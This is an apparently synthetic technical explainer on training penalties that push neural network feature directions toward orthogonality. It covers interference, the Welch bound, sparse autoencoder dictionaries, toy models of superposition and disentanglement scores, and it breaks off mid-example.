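# Training objectives that make neural network features orthogonal

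## Features, overlap and the different meanings of orthogonality

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out which properties of the network's input, called features, these numbers represent, such as whether a text is in French or a picture contains a dog. In many networks, a feature seems to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, involving many of the numbers, and the directions of different features may overlap. Orthogonality objectives are training terms that push these directions, or the activations along them, towards right angles.

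Training objectives that encourage orthogonal features were in use before interpretability researchers adopted them. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) cites earlier work that decorrelated activations to ease optimisation or to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. More recently, researchers have hoped that features at right angles will be easier to interpret and to change one at a time. The geometry alone does not guarantee this, partly because "orthogonal" has several meanings in this literature.

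### Feature directions and interference

Most of this work assumes a linear model of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector h as a sum to which every feature contributes its own direction, scaled by the feature's strength:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction, a vector with one entry for each of the layer's m neurons. Only the step from features to activations is linear, and a feature such as whether a text is in French is still a complicated function of the text. The model also does not fit everything. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, includes reports that days and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which a single direction with a strength cannot describe.

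The inner product of two vectors, ⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ, measures how much they point the same way. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the vectors are at right angles. If the directions are the columns of a matrix W, the Gram matrix WᵀW contains all their inner products, with squared lengths on the diagonal and the overlaps between different directions everywhere else. The directions are mutually orthogonal exactly when every entry off the diagonal is zero.

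The simplest way to read feature i from the activations is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. For directions of length 1 this gives

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ

The first term is the desired strength. The sum is interference, a false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

Two features with the unit-length directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.3, 0.954) have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is h = (1, 0). The reading for the second feature should be 0, but the inner product of w₂ and h is 0.3. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.25 would wrongly report that the second feature is active.

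The same overlap interferes with attempts to change the network. To delete the second feature, a researcher can subtract from h its component along w₂, which is 0.3w₂. This changes h to (0.91, −0.286) and lowers the reading of the first feature from 1 to 0.91, although the second feature is absent and deleting it should change nothing. Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, has the same problem. Adding 2w₂ raises the reading of the first feature by 0.6.

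In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) argue for separation in causal terms. They start from the principle that changing one mechanism in a system should not inform or influence the others, and apply it to features, so that intervening on one should not change the effects of the rest. In their analysis, the model's output depends on the feature strengths after multiplication by the Gram matrix, which changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.3) in the example above. Any nonzero off-diagonal entry in that matrix is therefore a distortion.

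This analysis assumes that later layers read each feature along its own direction, but a trained network need not do so. For the same two features, the vector v₂ = (0, 1.048) has inner product 1 with w₂ and 0 with w₁, so a layer that used v₂ would read the second feature without interference. If a layer read the first feature with v₁ = (1, −0.314), adding 2w₂ would no longer change that reading either. Such corrected readouts exist whenever no direction is a weighted sum of the others. A nonlinear step can also help. In the example, subtracting 0.3 and setting negative results to zero removes the false reading, but also shrinks a true reading of 1 to 0.7. The harm from an overlap therefore depends on what the rest of the network computes from it, which is not in the Gram matrix.

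Corrected linear readouts fail when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and in their terms it occurs when WᵀW has no inverse. The pair with cosine 0.3 is not in superposition in this sense, because two directions in a plane could be orthogonal. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) use the term more broadly in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, counting any two features with a nonzero inner product as in superposition. The narrower sense has the advantage of distinguishing overlap that training could remove from overlap that is unavoidable at that width.

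### Four properties under one name

Papers on orthogonal or "decorrelated" features may have any of the following in mind.

- Orthogonal directions: the vectors of two features meet at a right angle, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = 0.
- Decorrelated activations: over a dataset, two activations have no linear tendency to rise and fall together, E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)] = 0, where μᵢ and μⱼ are their averages.
- Statistically independent factors: the value of one factor gives no information about the values of the others, p(z₁, …, zₖ) = p(z₁) · … · p(zₖ).
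- Alignment with single neurons: a feature's direction has only one nonzero entry, wᵢ = c·eₖ, where eₖ is 1 at neuron k and 0 elsewhere.

Two feature directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, which can be checked without any data. Correlation and independence describe how the strengths of the features vary across a dataset, so they can change with the data even if the network stays fixed. For example, texts that mention Paris often mention France, so the strengths of those two features will be correlated even if their directions are orthogonal.

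Features can also overlap when neuron activations are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues discuss three features whose unit directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If the features' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the layer's two neurons have zero covariance. A penalty on that covariance would therefore be zero, even though all three features interfere with one another.

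Orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated activations. *Neural Random Projection* states that an orthogonal weight matrix in a fully connected layer keeps the outputs uncorrelated if the inputs are uncorrelated. The inputs must also have equal variances. For example, if uncorrelated inputs x and y have variances 4 and 1, rotating them by 45°, an orthogonal transformation, gives outputs (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 with a covariance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6.

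Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, z and z² are uncorrelated but not independent, because z determines z².

Orthogonality, zero correlation and independence can coincide when activations are normally distributed. If the activations have covariance matrix M, linear readouts along vectors a and b have covariance aᵀMb, and because the readouts are jointly normal, they are independent when this covariance is zero. *CausalAdv* (2021), a work on robustness to adversarial inputs, uses this to separate the content of an image from its style. Its lemma assumes a normally distributed representation and measures orthogonality with the weighted inner product aᵀMb. When M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary inner product, and orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent readouts are the same. Sparse features, which are zero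 on most inputs, are far from normally distributed, so a method that gives a language model's features one of these properties does not necessarily give them the others.

### Orthogonal features and polysemantic neurons

Alignment with neurons matters because neurons are the easiest units to inspect. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If every feature had a neuron to itself, a researcher could catalogue a layer's features by inspecting one neuron at a time.

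Neurons can be polysemantic even when features are orthogonal. Rotating two neuron-aligned features by 45° gives the directions w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The first neuron then carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the second (f₁ − f₂)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features. The inner product of w₁ and w₂ is still zero, so a readout along either direction recovers its feature exactly, without interference from the other.

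*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of circles that vary in size and shade, encoded in a plane. When the encoding is rotated so that the two factors lie at right angles to each other but off the axes, the usual scores for disentanglement (the separation of factors into separate parts of a representation) are the worst possible. A skewed encoding that leaves out the largest light circles and the smallest dark ones scores better because it lies partly along the axes. Geyer and colleagues consider the rotated encoding as good as one aligned with the axes for predicting size and shade, and the skewed one worse.

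Whether rotation matters for interpretation depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying an invertible linear transformation to word embeddings and undoing it in the next layer's weights produces an identical model. The axes of such a space have no special meaning, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something in the architecture singles out the axes. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately does this and encourages features to line up with neurons, although they often don't.

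Superposition and polysemanticity are different. Superposition forces features to share some neurons because there are more features than neurons, but the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that other neurons in the same layer may stay monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, because it may also come from a rotation or from redundancy introduced by training noise. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

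The debate about neurons reopened in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, those of the image model InceptionV1. He blamed weak tools and faults in the architecture instead. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

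These results concern neurons and don't settle the angles between feature directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that a typical transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. If Linsefors is right, neurons that each have one clear function still add overlapping vectors to the residual stream, and steering there would cause interference even for someone who understood every neuron.

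### Penalties and where they act

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it performs its task. An orthogonality objective adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero when the chosen property holds and grows with the violation. The constant λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 training is unchanged, while a large λ can reduce the network's accuracy by pushing vectors toward right angles. One common penalty, which *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) applies to image networks, is half the sum of the squared cosine similarities over all ordered pairs of vectors. For two vectors with cosine 0.3, it equals 0.09. With λ = 0.1, making them orthogonal would reduce the weighted penalty by 0.009, so the overlap persists if removing it would raise the task loss by more than that. The slope of a squared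 cosine is also zero at a right angle, so a small overlap usually remains wherever it lowers the task loss.

The penalty can act on the weights, as in the 2016 work, where it applies to each neuron's incoming weights, the numbers by which the neuron multiplies its inputs. These weight vectors are directions for reading, like v₁ and v₂ above, and making them orthogonal does not by itself make the feature directions orthogonal.

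Penalties on activations, unlike penalties on weights, are computed from data. *Self-Orthogonality Module* (2020) lists the two kinds separately and includes DeCov, which reduces the covariances between hidden activations, in the first. In generative models, which learn to produce data such as images from a short code, the penalty can apply to the latent variables that make up the code, often to make them independent.

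Finally, researchers can leave the trained network as it is and apply the penalty to a dictionary of directions fitted to its activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace to decades of work on sparse coding. An SAE is a second network that takes an activation vector h from the first and tries to rebuild it from a few parts. An encoder computes a long list of latents, z = ReLU(Uh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then adds up one direction per latent, weighted by the latent's value, to give the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the decoder directions, and there are many more of them than h has dimensions. In the basic version, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes it, training minimises

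‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to name the concept. The decoder directions are candidates for the network's feature directions, but a good reconstruction does not prove that they are the right ones, as Shi and colleagues stress.

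This basic loss does not directly constrain the angles between decoder directions. Miller and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of columns of D. They then freeze the decoder, insert the SAE into the language model and fine-tune the model around it, so that every later layer has to use the nearly orthogonal directions. Without the fine-tuning, the penalty changes only the SAE's description of the network, and the network's own feature directions may overlap as much as before.

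## How many nearly orthogonal features fit in a layer

The dictionary that Miller and colleagues penalise has 65,536 directions in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so their penalty can never reach zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that if cosine similarities up to a small fixed limit are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. The usefulness of a penalty therefore depends on how small the overlaps can get and how small they would be without it.

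### The lowest possible overlap

For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the Welch bound limits how low the mutual coherence can go:

max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

It follows from a limit on the sum of all squared inner products, which includes each vector's product with itself:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n²/m

The proof uses the Gram matrix, which has n rows and columns but at most m nonzero eigenvalues, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the ones on the diagonal. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared inner products. This sum is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal n/m, which makes it m × (n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that mean.

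*Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) includes a theorem that the sum of squares reaches its minimum exactly when the vectors form a unit-norm tight frame. In a tight frame, WWᵀ = (n/m)I, so the vectors cover all parts of the space equally. The Welch bound on coherence is harder to reach, because all pairs of vectors in the tight frame must also have the same absolute cosine (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). No such set of real vectors has more than m(m + 1)/2 members. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the Welch bound is therefore lower than any coherence the vectors can achieve. Among a hundred vectors in a plane, for example, some pair must have an absolute cosine above 0.999, but the Welch bound only guarantees 0.70. *Two are better than one* (2011) gives better bounds for such cases.

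### Random directions and trained dictionaries

With m = 2,304 and n = 65,536, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is about 4.19 × 10⁻⁴. Random unit vectors come close to this without any training. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/m, and the expected squared inner product of two random unit vectors is also 1/m, or about 4.34 × 10⁻⁴. Training with a penalty on the sum of squared overlaps could therefore lower the mean by at most 3.5% compared with random vectors.

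Trained directions overlap more than random ones, so such a penalty can remove more overlap in a trained dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured this in 40 released matrices, including 24 SAE decoders. They divided the interference that remains with the best linear readout for each direction by the Welch minimum. This ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random matrices of the same shapes, and between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the released ones. Using plain inner products as the readout could only increase the excess.

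Borobia and colleagues then checked whether SAE training itself produces the excess by training SAEs with the same recipe on a language model and on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten pairs of layers, the SAEs for the random copy had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, so the excess comes mainly from what the language model has learned. A sum-of-squares penalty on a dictionary of this kind therefore mostly undoes learned clustering, and we cannot tell from the geometry whether the clusters are errors or reflect real relations between concepts.

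In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output layers of four families of open language models, which have one vector per token in the vocabulary. The mean squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is their dimension. Random vectors follow the same rule, so this result alone is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

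### Nearest neighbours

An average over two billion pairs can hide a few large overlaps. The cosine between two random unit vectors is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 0.021 here. The largest of n such values lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from zero, so a random vector's nearest neighbour has an absolute cosine of roughly

√(2 ln n / m) ≈ 0.10

This is almost five times the typical overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions in *SynthSAEBench*, a test of SAEs on artificial data with known features, and reported an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15. The formula above gives 0.16. Their appendix prints the formula without the factor 2, which would give 0.11. The width of the layer matters much more than the number of features, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. They calculate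 that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions have an average nearest-neighbour cosine below 0.1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also write that the best possible placement is hardly better than a random one by this measure. That is too pessimistic for dictionaries of the size discussed here. Kerdock codes, known since the 1970s, yield 513 orthogonal bases of a 1,024-dimensional space, with cosines of ±1/32 between vectors from different bases. Sixty-four of these bases contain 65,536 vectors, and no two of them have a cosine above 1/32 in absolute value. These vectors would fit easily into 2,304 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour cosine could therefore fall to less than a third of its random value, although the mean squared overlap can hardly fall at all.

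Large overlaps matter when a researcher wants to recover the active features from an activation vector. Miller and colleagues restate a classical guarantee: if at most K features are active, only one set of K or fewer can produce the vector, provided that

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the mutual coherence. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.13, and the guarantee covers only four active features. With the Kerdock vectors it covers 16. Miller and colleagues allow 20 active latents, more than either figure. The guarantee is a worst case, however, and recovery often works well beyond it.

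Small overlaps also add up. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions in an m-dimensional layer are random, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of √(k/m). In 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.09 for 20 active features but 0.47 for 500, which is enough to hide many true signals. The number of features that fit in a layer therefore depends on how many are active at once and how later layers read them. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Methods that search for the fewest features that explain the activations can succeed with a width that grows only linearly with that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

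### The form of the penalty

The sum of squared inner products has many different minima. Five unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon reach the lowest value possible in two dimensions. Each has a cosine of 0.309 with two of the others and −0.809 with the remaining two. Its squared inner products, including the one with itself, add up to 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5. The total for all five vectors is 12.5, which equals n²/m with n = 5 and m = 2. A sum-of-squares penalty therefore cannot improve this arrangement, even though each vector has a large overlap with two others.

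A more serious problem is that a set containing duplicate vectors can have the same sum of squares as a set of evenly spaced ones. If e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors along the two axes of a plane, the set e₁, e₁, e₂, e₂ has the same sum of squares as four directions spaced evenly at 45°.

| Four unit vectors in a plane | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers | Largest absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
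| e₁, e₁, e₁, e₂ | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| e₁, e₁, e₂, e₂ | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 8 | 6 | 0.71 |

Both sets with a sum of 8 are tight frames. Rotating one copy of the pair e₁, e₂ by any angle leaves the sum unchanged, so the duplicates can be rotated continuously into the even spread without changing the penalty. The penalty's gradient doesn't separate the duplicates either. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is 4WWᵀwᵢ, which equals 4(n/m)wᵢ in a tight frame. This points along wᵢ, so it could only change the vector's length, which is fixed at 1.

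*A genetic algorithm to generate maximally orthogonal frames in complex space* (2025) reports that Benedetto and Fickus proved that every local minimum of the sum of squares is also a global minimum. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to get stuck at a poor value of the penalty, but it may still end at an arrangement with duplicate directions. Two dictionary latents with the same direction would add the same vector to the reconstruction, and steering with either would have the same effect.

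Other penalties do separate the two cases. *Universal optimal configurations for the p-frame potentials* (2019) studies the sum of |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩|ᵖ over pairs of different vectors. The sum of squares is the case p = 2, and larger powers give more weight to large overlaps. As p goes to infinity, minimising the sum becomes equivalent to minimising the mutual coherence. In the example above, p = 4 already gives the even spread a lower penalty. A penalty on each vector's squared cosine with its nearest neighbour, the kind used in an SAE called OrtSAE, also separates the cases, averaging 1 for the duplicates and 0.5 for the even spread.

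The experiment in *SynthSAEBench* fits this analysis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of squares, then measured an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.15, which is still about what random placement would give.

### The toy model of superposition

These geometric limits apply to any set of vectors, whether or not a network would benefit from storing so many. To find out when superposition arises in training, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, which it compresses into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover:

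x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each reading. The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and summed over the data:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

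In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of exactly opposite directions). At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. At every level of sparsity, a version without the ReLU stored only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions.

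The version without the ReLU is easier to analyse. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second measures interference and, apart from the importance weights, is the same sum-of-squares penalty that researchers add to other networks. In a linear network, squared error therefore already includes an orthogonality penalty. Storing more than m features never lowers this loss, but it can leave the loss unchanged if the features are equally important.

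The ReLU removes much of the interference. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. The false reading for feature j is then ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ). With zero bias, this is zero whenever the inner product is negative. A negative bias also makes it zero for small positive inner products. In the pentagon, for example, the network could give each direction a squared length of 1.447 and set each bias to −0.447. Neighbouring directions would have an inner product of 0.447, which the bias cancels exactly, and the output for the active feature would be 1.447 − 0.447 = 1.

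This correction makes weak features read too low, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals. A feature at strength 0.5 would read only 0.28. The correction also fails when several features are active at once. If two features whose directions are 144° apart are both at strength 1, each reading is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU sets both to zero. Superposition therefore works in this network only if features are sparse enough that several are rarely active at once.

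The trade-off can be calculated for two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature and always output the average value of the second. The expected loss is then I₂(p/3 − p²/4), where p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. The network can also store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It then recovers both perfectly unless both are active, and the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. As features become rarer, the loss from sharing falls in proportion to p², which is faster than the loss from ignoring one feature, which falls roughly in proportion to p. For equally important features, sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 16%.

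Elhage and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with trained networks and found an abrupt change in both. As sparsity or importance crossed a threshold, the best solution switched directly from one arrangement to the other. They call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

When the toy model had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained feature directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality as its squared length divided by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including itself, onto its direction. This is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair. The dimensionalities clustered at 1/2 and a few other values, such as 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of the shapes lay in subspaces orthogonal to one another,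 so each feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Common penalties on squared cosines also fail to distinguish opposite directions from identical ones, because squaring removes the sign. The set e₁, −e₁, e₂, −e₂ therefore gets the same penalty as e₁, e₁, e₂, e₂, whether the penalty sums over all pairs or uses only each feature's nearest neighbour. Yet a ReLU in this network can separate opposite directions perfectly as long as only one feature is active, whereas no readout can separate identical ones. A penalty on squared cosines would therefore push the network away from the form of sharing that adds least to its loss.

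### The effect of the loss function

Elhage and colleagues obtained superposition with squared error, but their result depends on the ReLU after the readout. In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil studied networks with a purely linear readout and found that squared error then does not favor superposition. They trained networks to store three to five features in two dimensions. When exactly one feature was active at a time, squared error produced a different arrangement in almost every run, often with two directions nearly identical. An L⁴ loss, the mean fourth power of the error, consistently spread the directions apart, as did the cross-entropy loss used for choosing one answer among several. Binary cross-entropy, which scores each feature as a separate yes-or-no question, spread out three features but stored only two when there were four or five.

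An example with three features in two dimensions shows the difference. The table gives the error summed over the three outputs and averaged over the three possible inputs, with the readout scaled to minimise this error.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two features share a direction | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions at 120° | 1/3 | 1/27 |

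Squared error is the same in all three cases because one large error counts as much as several smaller ones with the same sum of squares. The fourth power gives the large error more weight and so favours an even spread. Linda and Phil suspect that the tie under squared error holds for any number of features, provided that one is active at a time and the directions span all m dimensions. Ordinary least squares confirms this, because the best linear readout turns the whole network into a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace, and its average squared error is 1 − m/n whatever the directions are.

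The loss also matters when a layer has to compute something with its features. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The neurons' own ReLUs come before the linear readout, so they cannot filter interference out of the output. With squared error, the network computed half of the functions well and ignored the other half, but with the L⁴ loss it computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3% of the mean error with the L⁴ loss, compared with almost 100% with squared error. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution.

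The researchers also explained how the L⁴ network worked. It assigned each feature to a combination of five to seven neurons. Features shared neurons, but each had its own combination. To test this, the researchers moved the activation values of one feature onto the neurons of another. In every case, the readout then gave its largest output for the second feature. The network's outputs were also all slightly too small, which reduced leakage into the many inactive features.

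Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks trained on a single family of tasks. The remaining interference was 19 to 32 times the Welch minimum after training with squared error, even with the best linear readout, and 1.0002 times the minimum with the L⁴ loss.

These results complicate any test of an orthogonality penalty on a toy model. If the task loss is the same with and without superposition, a very small penalty can determine whether the network uses superposition, without affecting performance. Linda ran into a similar problem when adding noise to the inputs of a toy network. As Linda had expected, the noise reduced the number of neurons that each small computation used, but it eliminated almost all superposition instead of leaving an intermediate amount. A penalty that seems harmless in such a model could substantially hurt one whose performance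 depends on superposition.

Language models probably belong to the second group, since they are trained with cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues suggest may encourage superposition. In their version of the toy model, they controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training. With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed its sign, so that short vectors grew towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. These networks represented about m²/2 features most strongly, and the directions of those features were much closer to the ideal equiangular arrangement than random directions would be. Training kept the overlaps between important features small without any explicit penalty, and the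 larger overlaps involved features that rarely occurred.

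## Scoring disentanglement against known factors

In a toy model, the feature directions are the columns of W, so researchers can compute the angles between them. They don't know the feature directions in a network trained on images, so they often score disentanglement on artificial images generated from known factors. The dataset dSprites, for example, has 737,280 images that vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3DShapes has 480,000 images of scenes that vary in six factors, three of them hues.

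The network being scored is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses each image to a few latents and rebuilds the image from them. The latents z₁, …, z_L form the code, and a score compares the code with the true factors g₁, …, g_K. Most scores reach their maximum only if each factor has its own separate latent, a stronger condition than orthogonality.

### Scores based on single latents

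The mutual information I(zⱼ; gₖ) is the amount by which knowing latent zⱼ reduces the uncertainty about factor gₖ. That uncertainty is the factor's entropy, H(gₖ), which is 1 bit for a factor with two equally likely values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, combined the two in the mutual information gap (MIG):

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; gₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; gₖ)] / H(gₖ)

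Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latents with the most and second most information about gₖ. MIG is 1 if each factor has one latent that determines it and no other latent carries information about it. It is 0 if the two best latents for every factor are equally informative. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best latent's information because the best latent's information alone could be high even in a rotated or redundant code. In their view, a disentangled model has only one latent related to each factor.

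MIG does not check whether each latent encodes only one factor. *FAVAE* (2019) describes models in which strong regularisation gathered all the factors in a single latent. This made MIG large, so the experiments had to exclude such cases.

The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) is also a gap between the two best latents for each factor. According to *Decafs* (2026), it replaces mutual information with correlation for continuous factors and with a decision tree's predictions for discrete ones. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) notes that one latent may capture several factors despite a high SAP score, a weakness MIG shares. Modularity, by contrast, is high if each latent has information about at most one factor. To compute the FactorVAE score, researchers hold one factor fixed while the others vary, find the latent that varies least, and measure how accurately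 a majority-vote classifier predicts the fixed factor from that latent.

Eastwood and Williams proposed a set of three scores in 2018, called DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher first trains a probe, a small model that predicts the factors from the code. The probe yields a table R, in which Rᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the importance of latent i for predicting factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, the share of latent i's importance that belongs to factor j. The scores are then

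- Disentanglement: D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, with Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ and weights ρᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ.
- Completeness: C = (1/K) Σⱼ Cⱼ, with Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.
- Informativeness: I = (1/K) Σⱼ (1 − the probe's average error on factor j).

Dᵢ is 1 if latent i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Cⱼ is 1 if a single latent predicts factor j and 0 if all latents contribute equally. The original probes were a sparse linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses gradient boosting, another tree method, with 10,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing.

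Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added a measure of how easily a probe can use the information. Raw pixels contain nearly everything about the factors, but a linear probe does badly on them. For this score, explicitness, researchers train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the error on new data against capacity. If A is the area between this curve and its lowest value, then

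E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓᵇ − ℓ*)]

where ℓᵇ is the error of a baseline such as always guessing the average, and ℓ* is the best possible error. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best value as capacity grows.

The other addition is size, S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of latents. It is included because larger codes tend to score better on both informativeness and explicitness. Eastwood and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on images with seven factors. With 10 latents, informativeness was already 0.99, but explicitness was only 0.72. With 500 latents, explicitness rose to 0.93, while the size score fell from 0.7 to 0.01.

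Two simpler scores are common in research on identifiability, the conditions under which a method is certain to recover the true factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σₖ |corr(gₖ, z_π(k))|

Linear R² uses the whole code at once. A linear regression on all the latents predicts each factor, and

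R² = 1 − Σ(g − ĝ)² / Σ(g − ḡ)²

where ĝ is the prediction, ḡ is the factor's average and the sums run over the test samples. The result is then averaged over the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference and journal papers on identifiability from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two.

### Two factors turned by 45°

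A small example separates these scores from orthogonality. Let g₁ and g₂ be independent factors that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the code be

z₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2,  z₂ = (g₁ − g₂)/√2

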